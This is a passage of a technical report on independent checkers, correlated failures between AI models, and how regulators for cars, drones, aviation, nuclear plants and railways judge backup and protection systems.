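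A vote among five programs raised reliability from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from one model, the vote achieved only 24% of that gain. Changing the programming language helped a little, and changing the prompt hardly helped at all. The best pair of models reached 97%, but the stronger of the two reached 98% alone.

Nogueira and colleagues also read about 650 faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs showed 16 different patterns of test failures, yet most stemmed from the same misconception about how to use the input. Engineers who compare only which tests fail can therefore mistake one shared cause for many separate ones.

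The studies disagree about stronger models. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, while Goel's and Kim's teams found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes. They may disagree because they measured different things. When writing code, weak models share simple faults that strong ones avoid, such as using a method that is too slow for large inputs. On multiple-choice questions, strong models' remaining errors may be the same few attractive wrong answers. Nogueira's study also left out the largest models. An assessor has no good reason at present to assume that upgrading a model will make a pair more or less independent. Both code studies are preprints and concern small, self-contained programs.

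### Which remedies help

Each remedy removes some shared errors and leaves others:

| Remedy | What it can catch | Shared errors that remain |
|---|---|---|
| A model from another vendor | Mistakes peculiar to one model | Cases that are hard for every model |
| A model trained on different data | Errors caused by gaps in one data set | Errors caused by an ambiguous specification |
| A deterministic tool, such as a program that detects memory errors | The kinds of fault it was written for | Every other kind of fault |
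| Formal proof | Departures from the formal specification | A wrong specification, or wrong assumptions about the hardware |
| Human review | A requirement that doesn't serve its purpose | Mistakes that people and models both make |

Experiments on changing the vendor give mixed results. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, Claude's review raised GPT-5.5's pass rate from 72% to 90%, while GPT-5.5's review of its own work raised it to 84%. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's work, changing the vendor did harm. In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text. A review by the model that wrote the pieces and a review by another vendor's model together found 57% of the errors, while two reviews by the first model found 43%. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so the improvement may have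 come from a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song is the only author, and his audit could not verify the original records of the same-model reviews.

Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, planted 46 faults in three small services. A model that hadn't seen the builder's conversation or tests detected more of the faults than the builder's own tests did. Using a model from another provider added nothing. Hiding the builder's reasoning from the checker may therefore matter more than changing the provider. But the builder's programs were correct, so the study didn't test the case that worries Sion and April most, in which code and tests agree because both rest on the same misreading of the specification. Like Song, they planted the faults, so their results show how well a checker finds faults in general, not whether it shares the builder's mistakes.

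None of these studies varied the training data alone, so the benefit of different data is still a guess. Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that changing the models' internal architecture may not be enough to make their errors differ. Checking that two models were trained on different data is also difficult. Besides disclosure by vendors, Ghanem suggests planting recognisable items in public sources to see which models pick them up.

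Ghanem prefers deterministic tools and formal proof wherever they apply, because they aren't trained on the same data as the writer. A memory checker would find a memory error in the drone's software whichever model wrote it, but it couldn't find a wrong top speed in the specification. A proof could have caught the circle mistake only if the formal specification described the right circle. If an AI model had also written the specification, it might have described the wrong one. Ghanem's example is seL4, an operating-system kernel whose proof also relies on assumptions about the compiler, the hardware and the start-up code.

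People can question the requirement itself, which neither tools nor proofs do. Ghanem expects people's errors to overlap less with a model's than another model's would, because people learn differently. As evidence, Ghanem cites work showing that images altered to fool image classifiers influence people only when they have very little time to look. The angle mistakes of 1986 and 2026 are a reason for caution, because people and AI models found the same part of the specification hard. Nobody has yet measured whether a reviewer's ratio rises when the reviewer sees the model's verdict first.

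The company can test human reviewers with the same protocol it uses for models. It can also plant faults in their routine work and compare how often they overrule the machine with how often the machine is wrong. A reviewer who never overrules a machine known to make mistakes is probably not checking it. For the drone, reviewers would be most useful examining the warning distance and its assumptions, since conventional tools can check most of the code.

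### When the test set has the same blind spots

All these measurements depend on the test set, and the people who build it may overlook the same things as the people who built the components. If nobody at the company has thought of radar echoes from a passing crane, nobody will test for them, and the planner and the checker could both fail beside every crane without affecting the measured ratio.

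Recorded errors have the advantage of coming from real flights, but somebody has to recognise each one as an error. If the company finds the planner's errors by looking through the checker's alarms, it will never find an error that the checker missed, and the measured miss rate will be zero however bad the checker is. If the map is wrong, flights across the true boundary will be recorded as normal. The company needs another way to determine where the drone was relative to the true boundary, such as a separate tracking system and a fresh survey of the boundary, at least for a sample of flights.

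An independent assessor could also build part of the test set from accident reports and other operators' records. The assessor should not show it to the developers, because they may tune the components to pass test cases they know. Ghanem recommends treating the set as sensitive and changing it regularly.

Comparing lists made by two teams gives a rough estimate of how many conditions both teams missed. Suppose one team lists 40 conditions that might defeat both components, another lists 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60%. If its 30 conditions are also 60% of all such conditions, there are 50 in total. The two lists together contain 46, so about four are missing. This estimate assumes that the teams overlook conditions independently. If they have similar training and read the same accident reports, they probably overlook the same conditions,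 and more than four are missing.

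## What regulators ask of road vehicles and aircraft

Regulators differ on how much a checker may contribute to a safety case. The new international rules for self-driving cars let the manufacturer choose the architecture. For some flights, European drone rules require that no single failure take the drone beyond a set distance, which is hard to achieve without something like a checker. International air traffic rules do not allow collision avoidance equipment to count towards the safety of normal separation between aircraft.

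### Two UN instruments for self-driving cars

On 24 June 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29) adopted two sets of rules on automated driving systems. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules cover cars whose drivers may stop watching the road but must take over when asked, and everything more automated. They do not cover ordinary driver assistance, such as adaptive cruise control.

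The two instruments make similar demands but belong to different treaties:

| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation No. 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Effect in a country that applies it | Its authority can approve vehicle types, and other countries recognise the approvals | It starts a national process to adopt all or part of the rules |
| Who judges the safety case | The type-approval authority | Whoever national law appoints |
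| Position in October 2026 | Open to objections | Adopted, with national action to follow |

After the June vote, Regulation No. 185 can enter into force no earlier than the end of January 2027. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the Regulation takes effect unless more than a fifth of them do. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) predicted entry into force within about a month, which can't be right for this Regulation. Even once it is in force, no car will automatically be allowed to drive itself. electrive's *UNECE adopts regulatory framework for fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) notes that individual states still issue the approvals.

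The first approval is especially important because authorities in countries that recognize it may not have the duty or the expertise to notice if the first authority misjudged the safety case. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for approval authorities also apply to those that only receive another country's approval. The United Kingdom replied that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval, according to the session report in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

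### What the manufacturer has to show

Japan's representative told WP.29 that the rules rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and in-service monitoring than on strict test methods with pass marks (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). The manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human.

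Under the draft Global Technical Regulation, a safety case has three parts: a description of the system, a safety concept, and an argument built from claims and evidence. It has to cover normal driving, critical situations and failures, including what the car does at the limits of its operating domain. This account comes from comments on the draft by Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, and the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the US car industry's lobby group.

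The Alliance objects that nobody has defined how safely a competent and careful human drives, or how many "reasonably foreseeable" situations are enough. Draft guidance partly addresses the second objection. According to a summary on GlobalAutoRegs (2026), assessors can judge coverage by the operating environment, the driving skills needed, the types of scenario and the rules of the road, and none of these is enough alone. This helps assessors find gaps, but the guidance doesn't define how many situations are enough.

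The draft also requires an independent review of the safety case. The Alliance notes that the draft does not say whether the reviewer must come from outside the company, and wants to allow reviewers from a separate part of the company. Consumer Reports worries that without real outside scrutiny, safety cases could become unreviewed self-attestations. Either way, the requirement covers only the assessor's independence, so a car could meet it even if its primary system and its checker shared a camera.

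**Auditing the company.** A safety management system is the set of responsibilities and procedures by which a company manages safety throughout a product's life. UN News (2026) reports that the rules require an audited one. Proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs would have the authority, or a technical service that it appoints, check that the company's safety policy covers:

- its principles and objectives
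- the risks inherent in automated driving
- who is responsible for what
- evidence of commitment to safety
- ways of involving staff

The Alliance complains that the draft does not clearly specify what qualifications auditors need or how often audits should take place, and that it leaves open whether one country will accept another's audits. For a company with a checker, an audit could establish that engineers have to repeat the dependent failure analysis after a design change, but not that the analysis was right.

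Manufacturers have to combine simulation, track tests and road tests, and show that their simulators are credible. The draft's requirements extend to the qualifications of the people who work on the simulation tools. The Alliance calls this too prescriptive and wants assessors to judge the simulator's results instead. Comparing those results with real tests is better evidence than a list of qualifications, but engineers can do so only for situations they have also tested in reality, and they use simulators mostly for situations they haven't. For those, the assessor has to rely partly on how the simulator was built and by whom.

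An authority may also run its own confirmatory tests. The draft guidance lets assessors choose scenarios from the system description, the safety concept and the claims in the case, including scenarios outside the operating domain. The testing laboratory doesn't need formal accreditation. To test a checker this way, an assessor will need the manufacturer's help to create situations in which the checker has to act.

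### A fallback, but no compulsory checker

A car that can't continue safely must reach a "mitigated risk condition", the UN term for a safe state or the nearest available substitute. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises the proposed guidance that the car should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on, possibly with its hazard lights flashing. The performance requirements specify when the car must reach this condition but not how.

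The rules therefore require a fallback, and a manufacturer needs some way to detect when to use it. According to published accounts, they do not require a separate checker. A manufacturer could use one or argue that a single system detects its own failures well enough. The older UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, leaves a similar choice and mentions redundancy with a separate system only as one possible way to handle failures.

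This freedom matters most for "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model does everything from interpreting camera images to choosing the manoeuvre. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN working group discuss whether such systems need their own requirements. According to the summary on GlobalAutoRegs (2026), Japan's reasons were that it is hard to see how these systems reach decisions, to reproduce their behaviour and to find the cause of an accident. A separate checker would be one response, but the group has yet to work out what the requirements should be.

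The same working group is considering a British paper on whether authorities could approve a driving system separately from the car it goes into. Separate approval would avoid repeating the assessment for every model, but according to the paper, suppliers might withhold information and legal responsibility could become unclear. Both problems would also arise if one company supplied the primary system and another the checker, because somebody needs to see both designs to find what they have in common.

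### What UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 add

UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, is built around the safety case. It lists topics that the case has to address, and a developer who leaves one out has to explain why. It doesn't prescribe an architecture or a pass mark. One of the topics is redundancy. A developer who relies on two components to back each other up has to consider what could defeat both, and whether a fault in one could stay hidden until the other fails. UL 4600 also calls for an assessment by someone independent of the developers.

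ISO/TS 5083:2025 is a technical specification for designing, verifying and validating automated driving systems. It replaced ISO/TR 4804, a 2020 technical report that set out the abilities such a system needs, including recognising when its normal performance has fallen short and continuing in a reduced mode after a failure. ISO/TS 5083 deals more directly with design than UL 4600 does. Developers use it alongside ISO 26262, which supplies the dependent failure analysis, but neither document gives a figure for how independent two components must be.

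Following either standard is voluntary, and an authority doesn't have to give compliance any weight. To use a standard as evidence, the manufacturer identifies the legal requirement that the standard is meant to satisfy, then shows that it followed the standard. The assessor decides whether this is enough. Official guidance can make that decision easier by naming standards. For example, the draft UN guidance lists Chinese standards on functional safety as references, and names ISO/IEC 17025 as relevant to judging a laboratory without requiring it. The Alliance goes further and wants compliance with established standards to count as compliance with the matching UN requirements.

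That would avoid duplicated work, but it could also hide a weak argument. A certificate to UL 4600 might show that the developer considered common causes of failure, but an assessor would still have to judge whether the developer's list was adequate. Wagner and Carlan add that self-driving cars often use technology that nobody has yet standardised, which makes it harder to build compelling arguments.

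### How Britain and the United States differ

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises vehicles to drive themselves, and a named company is responsible for how each one drives. The Act bases its safety standard on careful and competent human drivers, much as the UN rules do. Authorisation is separate from type approval, so a manufacturer needs both. The government plans to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. Gardner (2026), in *UN automated driving regulation*, expects the UN rules to help bring self-driving vehicles to Britain. The European Union has had its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022.

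The United States has no type approval. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) intervenes afterwards if it finds a defect. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party to the 1998 Agreement is expected to begin a national process after a vote for a global regulation. A country that finds it can't adopt the rules must explain why in writing. The Alliance argues that NHTSA has neither the legal power nor the technical staff to approve safety cases before cars go on sale.

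For now, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance. It opened a year-long consultation on 31 July 2026, and the updated guidance may include chapters on safety cases and safety management.

A US manufacturer may therefore sell a car before any outsider has read the car's independence argument. The first outsider to read it might be an investigator or an injured person's lawyer. The Alliance asks that internal safety analyses not be treated as admissions in court. The request is self-interested, but the problem is real. A good assurance case lists the reasons to doubt it, and a company has a motive to list fewer if it expects them to be used against it in court.

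### A car in which rules back up a learned driver

In January 2026, the chip company Nvidia presented the Mercedes-Benz CLA as the first production car with its complete driving software. Nvidia says the software runs two driving programs in parallel. An end-to-end learned program does most of the driving, while a conventional program, built on rules that engineers can inspect, provides redundancy and safety limits.

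Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said at the CES trade show that an evaluator assesses whether the learned program can handle the situation safely, and that the conventional program drives if the evaluator's confidence is too low. This resembles the Simplex switch, with the conventional program as the trusted controller.

An assessor would ask where the evaluator's confidence comes from. If the learned program supplies it, that program will keep control when it is wrong but reports high confidence. The assessor would also ask whether the two programs share cameras, a computer or a map, and whether the conventional program can take over from every state in which the switch might happen. Huang's description doesn't give enough detail to answer these questions.

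The safety organisation Euro NCAP gave the CLA five stars, based on its crash protection and its performance in tests such as emergency braking. Nvidia reports that the German inspection companies TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland have assessed parts of its platform and development process. These assessments are useful, but none measures how often the two programs fail together, and there seems to be no public figure for this.

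The driver of a CLA must keep watching the road, so the system counts as driver assistance and the UN instruments don't apply. Mercedes-Benz can rely on the driver as a further check. To sell the same software for use without supervision, it would need evidence that the software is safe without that check.

### How an aircraft applicant gets a method accepted

Aviation rules often state an objective, such as that a failure must not endanger the aircraft, and leave the method open. The method that an applicant uses to show that it meets the rule is called a means of compliance. The process runs roughly as follows:

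1. The applicant and the authority agree which rules apply. If no existing rule fits, the authority writes special conditions.
2. The applicant proposes a means of compliance for each rule, which may be a published standard, an adapted one or a new method.
3. The authority accepts the proposal, asks for changes or rejects it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) records difficult questions in issue papers, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in certification review items.
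4. The applicant produces the evidence, and the authority checks it.

The US rules for small aeroplanes allow industry standards as a means of compliance, but only if the FAA accepts them. EASA publishes its own list of acceptable means, and applicants may propose alternatives.

This determines the standing of ASTM F3269, the standard that surrounds a complex function with an assured monitor, switch and recovery function. Neither authority seems to have accepted it as a general means of compliance. The FAA sponsored LeClair and colleagues' work on approving ground collision avoidance for small aeroplanes, but the work's proposal doesn't bind the agency. An applicant can still propose F3269 for a particular aircraft, and should do so early. If the drone company staged its 2,995 demands first and the authority then rejected the architecture, two months of testing might be largely wasted.

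### Keeping a drone inside its area

European drone rules give more detail on what a checker must achieve. Operators whose flights carry a moderate risk usually follow the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), which EASA publishes as an acceptable means of compliance with Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947. SORA distinguishes the operational volume, the space where the drone is meant to stay, from the ground risk buffer, a strip around it where a drone that leaves the volume may come down.

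Under the basic containment requirement in version 2.0 of SORA, no probable failure of the drone, or of any external system supporting it, should take the drone out of the operational volume. A probable failure is one that engineers expect to happen at least once in the life of the equipment. The operator supports the claim that the drone meets this requirement with a design appraisal covering independence, separation and redundancy, as well as hazards such as ice and electromagnetic interference.

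Where the neighbouring area is more sensitive, for example because crowds gather there, the enhanced requirements apply:

| Enhanced requirement | What it means for the invented drone |
|---|---|
| The drone leaves the operational volume less than once in 10,000 flight hours | With ten-minute flights, less than 1 flight in 60,000 |
| No single failure of the drone or a supporting system takes it beyond the ground risk buffer | No one fault may defeat both the planner and the checker |
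| Software whose errors could lead directly beyond the buffer follows a recognised development standard | A learned planner cannot be the only protection |

In 2025 EASA adopted version 2.5, which grades containment as low, medium or high, so new applicants have to use its criteria. The older wording still shows how a regulator can require independence without specifying an architecture.

The company's own target of 1 flight in 1,000,000 is about 17 times stricter than the first requirement. However, the company should draw the edge of the operational volume at the boundary itself, with a buffer beyond it. With the ground radar, the parachute opens 125 metres inside the boundary. If the company drew the edge there, the planner's errors would take the drone across it on 1 flight in 1,000, which is 60 times too often, even if every parachute opened.

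The second requirement rules out the drone's original design, in which both components relied on satellite positioning, an external system. Making false positions rarer wouldn't help, because the requirement forbids the single failure, however unlikely. The ground radar removes this shared dependence.

A single-failure rule also has a gap, because it does not cover two failures together. If the parachute has been broken for a week when the planner errs, the drone can fly over the boundary and still comply with the second requirement. Only the first requirement, with its limit on frequency, forces the company to inspect the parachute often enough.

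An independent checker helps a learned planner most with the third requirement. The planner's errors can no longer directly take the vehicle beyond the buffer, so the company has a good argument that the planner needn't follow a software standard it could hardly meet. The authority will accept this argument only if it believes the checker is independent of the planner.

Most of the evidence for that is already in the company's independence argument and its tests of the motor cut-off and parachute. The company also has to show that a drone coming down at the worst speed in the worst permitted wind lands within the buffer.

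Delegated Regulation (EU) 2019/945, another European rule, is stricter about the trigger. It defines a class of drone, C6, that operators may fly beyond the pilot's sight under a standard scenario. The pilot must have a way to end the flight that is independent of both the automatic flight control and the function that keeps the drone within its programmed limits. The boundary checker is such a function, so a C6 version of the drone would need a second way to end the flight. The company avoids this requirement by using SORA instead of the standard scenario, but an assessor could reasonably ask why one checker is enough.

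### EASA's proposals for AI

In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment on the trustworthiness of AI in aviation. It proposes specifications and guidance for machine-learned systems that assist people or work alongside them. EASA left more autonomous systems for later, and these would probably include a planner that flies a delivery drone without a person involved in each decision.

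The proposal develops ideas from a concept paper that EASA issued in 2024. Under that paper, the system should monitor whether it is still within its operating domain, because the evidence from training and testing doesn't apply outside it. Applicants also have to consider whether the evidence about the learned component leaves too much risk. If it does, they should add a layer of protection, such as a monitor on the component's output that hands over to a conventional backup. EASA's reason is that developers may not always be able to explain a learned component well enough to rely on it alone.

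A checker is therefore one way to deal with the remaining risk, but the applicant must still produce evidence about the learned component. This is stricter than F3269, so an applicant who chose that standard to avoid work on the planner might still have to do some of it for EASA.

EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to incorporate the general specifications into the rules for particular fields of aviation. Until EASA issues final decisions, applicants can use the first proposal to prepare for discussions with the agency, but can't cite it as an accepted means of compliance.

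### Why collision avoidance earns no credit

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a set distance apart. If that fails, an airliner's last protection is the airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS). It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude, and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision is near. ACAS functions as a checker, although it isn't called one, and the pilots carry out the fallback.

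The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does not let this checker count towards the safety of normal separation. Its *Global Air Traffic Management Operational Concept* (2005) excludes collision avoidance systems from the calculation of the level of safety that separation requires. Its procedures for controllers (Doc 4444) require them to treat aircraft with ACAS the same as aircraft without it. Under Annex 11 to the Chicago Convention, the presence of ACAS in an area must not affect the decision on whether the area needs air traffic services.

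Crediting ACAS toward the safety target could lead to more collisions. Suppose, for illustration, that separation alone leaves one collision in every 10 million flight hours, which meets the target, and that ACAS prevents nine out of ten of those. The actual rate is then one in 100 million. If planners could count ACAS, they could let aircraft fly closer together until separation failed ten times as often, and the calculated rate would still meet the target. There would then be ten times as many collisions as before, and ACAS would be needed ten times as often.

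The two protections can also fail together. On 29 September 2006, a Boeing 737 and a small business jet collided over Brazil, killing all 154 people on the Boeing. Separation had already failed for other reasons when the jet's transponder stopped transmitting. Controllers then had no reliable altitude for the jet, which made the mistake harder to notice, and neither aircraft's collision avoidance system, the last protection, could warn of the other.

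People can also defeat the checker by not following its instructions. Over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002, a controller told one crew to descend while their collision avoidance system told them to climb. They followed the controller. The other aircraft was also descending, as its own system had instructed, and the two collided, killing 71 people.

The drone company designs the planner and the checker together, decides when a drone may fly, and can ground any drone whose checker is broken. The organisations that set separation distances don't control whether every aircraft has a working transponder or whether every crew obeys. The company's greater control makes credit for the checker easier to justify, but a regulator could still refuse it. If a regulator applied the air traffic rule to the drone, the planner would have to meet the whole target alone, which it can't do.

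## What regulators ask of nuclear plants, railways, medical devices, machinery and AI developers

British nuclear regulators let a protection system count towards a plant's safety target, but with current techniques they will not normally accept a claim that a single computerised system fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. They settled on this limit after decades of argument about whether anyone can show that protection software works.

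### Two bodies of evidence for nuclear software

The limit comes from *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation. Engineers can't work out the reliability of complex software as they would for a valve or a relay, so under the guide the plant operator has to provide two separate bodies of evidence.

The first is "production excellence", which means evidence that the supplier built the system well. The supplier should follow accepted standards, run a modern quality management system and test every function. People who did not specify or design the system should validate it before it goes to the site. A test on site must then show that it works with the rest of the plant.

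The second is "independent confidence-building". A team independent of the supplier examines the final software, how the supplier produced it and the test programme. Where practicable, the team should use different methods from the supplier's. For example, if the supplier compensated for weaknesses in its process by analysing the code with one tool, the independent team could use another. The team normally works only on the finished product, because checks on an earlier version might miss faults that the supplier introduced later.

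If many faults are found at this stage, ONR treats them as evidence of a poor production process that may have left similar faults elsewhere. Correcting the known faults is therefore not enough. The operator also has to re-examine the whole process and repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence.

Without this evidence, inspectors expect the claimed failure rate to be no better than about 3 in 10 demands. They are also wary of operators who combine several weak systems, because one software fault could defeat them all. Three systems that each fail on 3 in 10 demands would together fail on fewer than 3 in 100 if they were independent, but inspectors would normally accept a claim no better than about 1 in 10.

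To support the 1 in 10,000 limit with 99% confidence by testing alone, the operator would need about 46,000 tests without a failure. ONR highly recommends this kind of testing but does not let it replace the other evidence.

The drone company could use this approach for its boundary checker. The claimed failure probability of 1 in 1,000 is within the nuclear limit, but the company would need 4,603 staged demands instead of 2,995 to reach 99% confidence, which would take about three months at 50 a day. It would also have to hire a team from outside the checker's supplier to examine the final software. The planner is more like a plant's control system, and the procedure applies to control systems only when the claimed rate is below about 0.3 failures a year. Each drone's planner errs about seven times a year, so the procedure would not apply to it.

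### Sizewell B

Sizewell B, a reactor on England's east coast, was the first big test of this approach. Two systems can shut it down. The primary system runs on computers, and its software is about 100,000 lines long according to Littlewood and Rushby, partly because it also tests its own hardware. The secondary system, which does much less and uses hard-wired electronics, was the model for their idea of a checker simple enough to be possibly perfect.

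According to Hansard's *Sizewell B*, a minister told Parliament in 1991 that inspectors would not let the primary system's software operate until the plant's owner, Nuclear Electric, had made an acceptable safety case. Nuclear Electric then paid for an independent assessment that took about as much effort as developing the software.

Published accounts differ on the reliability figure. *The Use of Computers in Safety-Critical Applications*, a 1998 report by a study group for the Health and Safety Commission, gives the requirement as 1 failure in 1,000 demands for the primary system and 1 in 10,000 for the secondary. It says the assessors, including the regulator, agreed that the primary system met its figure. But a 2009 letter from the regulator gives the claim for the primary system alone as 1 in 10,000. Neither document explains the difference. The claim may have been stronger than the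 figure the assessors finally relied on.

The letter also gives a combined claim of 1 in 10 million for the most frequent faults. This is the product of the study group's two figures, so it seems to assume that the systems fail independently. That assumption is easier to defend with a hard-wired backup, which can't contain the same software fault. For two software systems, the study group suggested assuming that diversity improves reliability by little more than a factor of ten.

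Some experts wanted more evidence even for the 1 in 1,000 figure. They proposed testing the primary system on simulated demands chosen to match those it would meet in service. Reaching 99% confidence would have required about 4,600 tests without a failure. At about five minutes each, the tests alone would have taken 16 days. The study group found no objective way to decide whether the extra confidence was necessary. A regulator can therefore agree with an operator on a target and still have no rule for how confident to be that the system meets it.

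France avoided arguing over reliability figures for software. The operator EDF had convinced the regulator's technical advisers, whom the study group visited, that nobody could produce meaningful ones. The advisers relied instead on design rules, analysis and their own extra tests. Their assessment could still be demanding, but it produced no failure probability that they could multiply by another.

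### The EPR and its connected safety systems

The EPR, a reactor designed by the French companies Areva and EDF, originally had two computerised systems that could protect it. In a probabilistic analysis for Britain, the companies claimed that the main system would fail on 1 demand in 100,000 and the backup on 1 in 10,000. Together, these figures imply that both systems would fail on 1 demand in a billion, a hundred times better than the combined claim at Sizewell B.

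In April 2009 the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which then included the nuclear regulator, formally objected to two reliability claims for the UK EPR reactor. HSE's *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture Regulatory Issue RI-UKEPR-002* (2009) says the claims would be very difficult, if not impossible, to justify. The first was ten times stronger than the normal limit for computerised protection. The second, for the backup system, was at the limit for the highest safety class, although the backup belonged to a lower class and, as far as HSE knew, had not followed nuclear standards for protection systems. The companies had also studied how the plant's risk depended on these figures, and more credible values would have pushed the estimated risk close to or beyond the regulator's limits.

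A second objection was that less critical systems could send signals to the main protection system, including "permissives", which allow an action, and "vetoes", which block one. A faulty control computer might therefore push the reactor towards danger and also block the shutdown. The usual British practice was to let information flow only out of a protection system.

HSE also noted that one company had originally developed both computerised platforms, and that the main protection system used the same platform as one of the reactor's control systems. A fault in that platform could both cause an emergency and disable the protection against it. Operators in the control room had no displays or manual controls of the highest safety class to fall back on.

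Finland's regulator, STUK, had also raised questions in December 2008, and France's regulator, ASN, did so in October 2009. On 2 November 2009, they and Britain's HSE published the *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor*, which stated that a safety system should not fail together with the control system whose failures it guards against. The original EPR design did not meet this principle because of the "very high degree of complex interconnectivity" between the two systems. The companies agreed to change the architecture, and the regulators accepted that each country might adopt a different solution.

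About a year later, the British regulator closed its objection after the companies proposed these changes, according to World Nuclear News' *EPR system modifications satisfy UK regulator*:

- Network links between safety and control systems would carry information only from the highest safety class to lower ones.
- A hard-wired panel of the highest class would always show alarms and displays in the main control room, with a similar panel at the remote shutdown station.
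- The companies would build important control systems to a higher class than before.
- They would claim less for each computerised platform and add a safety system without computers to make up the difference.

The last change matters most for the probability calculation. Stricter development might have improved the two computerised systems, but it would not have given the companies good grounds for claiming one failure in a billion. They needed a system that a software fault could not defeat. They also had to produce the evidence British inspectors expect for the remaining software. In March 2011, the safety report gained a section on production excellence and independent confidence-building (EDF Energy, 2012).

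Changing the design was harder in Finland and France. World Nuclear News' *Focus on EPR's systems* notes that EPRs were already at an advanced stage of construction there, whereas Britain required the studies to be complete before construction began. The Finnish plant, however, already had a hardware backup, which HSE had cited as evidence that one was practicable.

British regulators still use the same tests. In a later assessment of the UK HPR1000, a Chinese reactor design, ONR reported that the applicant had found significant shortfalls in how its main computer platform was produced and had planned work to address them. ONR accepted a hardware-based secondary system as adequately diverse.

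### The American position, and AI in nuclear plants

Under a 1993 policy, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires an applicant for a digital protection system to do the kind of analysis that Preckshot describes, for each accident in the plant's safety analysis. If a shared software fault would defeat a necessary safety function, the plant needs a backup that the same fault is unlikely to disable. The backup may perform the same function or a different one that gives enough protection.

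This backup need not be of the highest safety grade if its quality is good enough. The NRC also allows realistic assumptions in the analysis, because it regards such a shared software failure as less likely than the accidents that plants must normally be designed to withstand. The NRC sets no general numerical limit like the British 1 in 10,000. Preckshot's diversity categories, from the same period, help an applicant argue that the backup is different enough.

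In 2023 the commissioners expanded the policy to let applicants use risk estimates to argue that a shared failure needs less protection than the older method would require. This avoids spending money on backups that hardly affect safety, but it brings back the difficult estimate that the 1993 method avoided. To show that a shared software failure adds little risk, the applicant has to estimate how likely it is or how much harm it would do.

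Neither country has detailed rules for approving AI in reactor protection. In 2024 the regulators of Britain, Canada and the United States published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. It recommends considering how much autonomy the AI has and how serious the consequences of its failure would be, and applying established engineering principles to the whole system. The paper sets out considerations, so an applicant can't cite it as an approved method. The British study group went further in 1998 and recommended against neural networks in systems that need high integrity.

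*Runtime Monitors and a WDT are implemented*, a research example from Autonomy and Verification, shows how the two British requirements might apply to a checker. It outlines part of an assurance case for a system with an AI component. The monitors use conventional software on separate hardware of a different type. A watchdog timer, a simple circuit that reacts if the main program stops sending it a regular signal, guards against a crash. The argument lists four possible approaches. All four call for production excellence, and three add a third-party examination as independent confidence-building. The case would still need evidence that the monitors and the AI do not depend on the same wrong data.

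### Train protection and automatic driving

Railways already let software of modest integrity drive trains full of passengers, because a separate system, automatic train protection, limits where the train may go and how fast. Under the European Train Control System (ETCS), the train receives the distance it may travel from trackside equipment or over a radio link. An onboard computer continuously calculates the highest speed from which the train could still stop in time, and applies the brakes if the train exceeds it, whether a person or a program is driving.

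Suppose that a train can brake at 0.7 metres per second squared and is travelling at 160 km/h, or 44.4 m/s. Its stopping distance is

44.4² / (2 × 0.7) = about 1,400 m

The protection system must act at least that far before the end of the permitted track, plus an allowance for reaction time and errors in the measured position and speed. The drone's warning distance is calculated similarly.

Only the protection computer, not the driving software, has to meet the highest integrity level. If the driving software brakes too late, the protection system intervenes and the train may arrive late. A railway can therefore adjust the driving software to save energy or time without repeating the whole safety case. London's Thameslink line has carried passengers on automatically driven trains with ETCS since 2018. EN 50129 does not count a control function and its protection function as two independent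 safety functions, so the railway can't relax the target for train protection on the grounds that the driving software is usually right.

The guarantee covers only hazards that the protection system has information about. ETCS protects against a train exceeding the speed or distance the signalling allows. The signalling detects other trains, but usually not a fallen tree, a person on the track or a car stuck on a level crossing. ETCS would not prevent a train within its permitted speed and distance from hitting an obstacle that the signalling had not detected.

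On Thameslink, a driver stays in the cab and watches the line. Driverless metros keep people and objects off the track with fences, tunnels and platform-edge doors. An open main line has fewer such barriers, so a driverless train there may need cameras or other sensors to detect obstacles. If a learned program interprets the images, that program has its own safety task. Train protection can't justify a lower integrity level for the program, because it won't detect obstacles the program misses. The German research project safe.trAIn worked on how to make a safety case for such a program on regional trains.

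The protection system depends on assumptions about the track, even for the hazard it does cover. On 31 October 2021, two trains collided near Salisbury in England after one slid past a red signal on rails with very little grip. That train had a British protection system, simpler than ETCS, that commanded emergency braking. The driver had already done the same, and the second command could not help because the wheels were already sliding.

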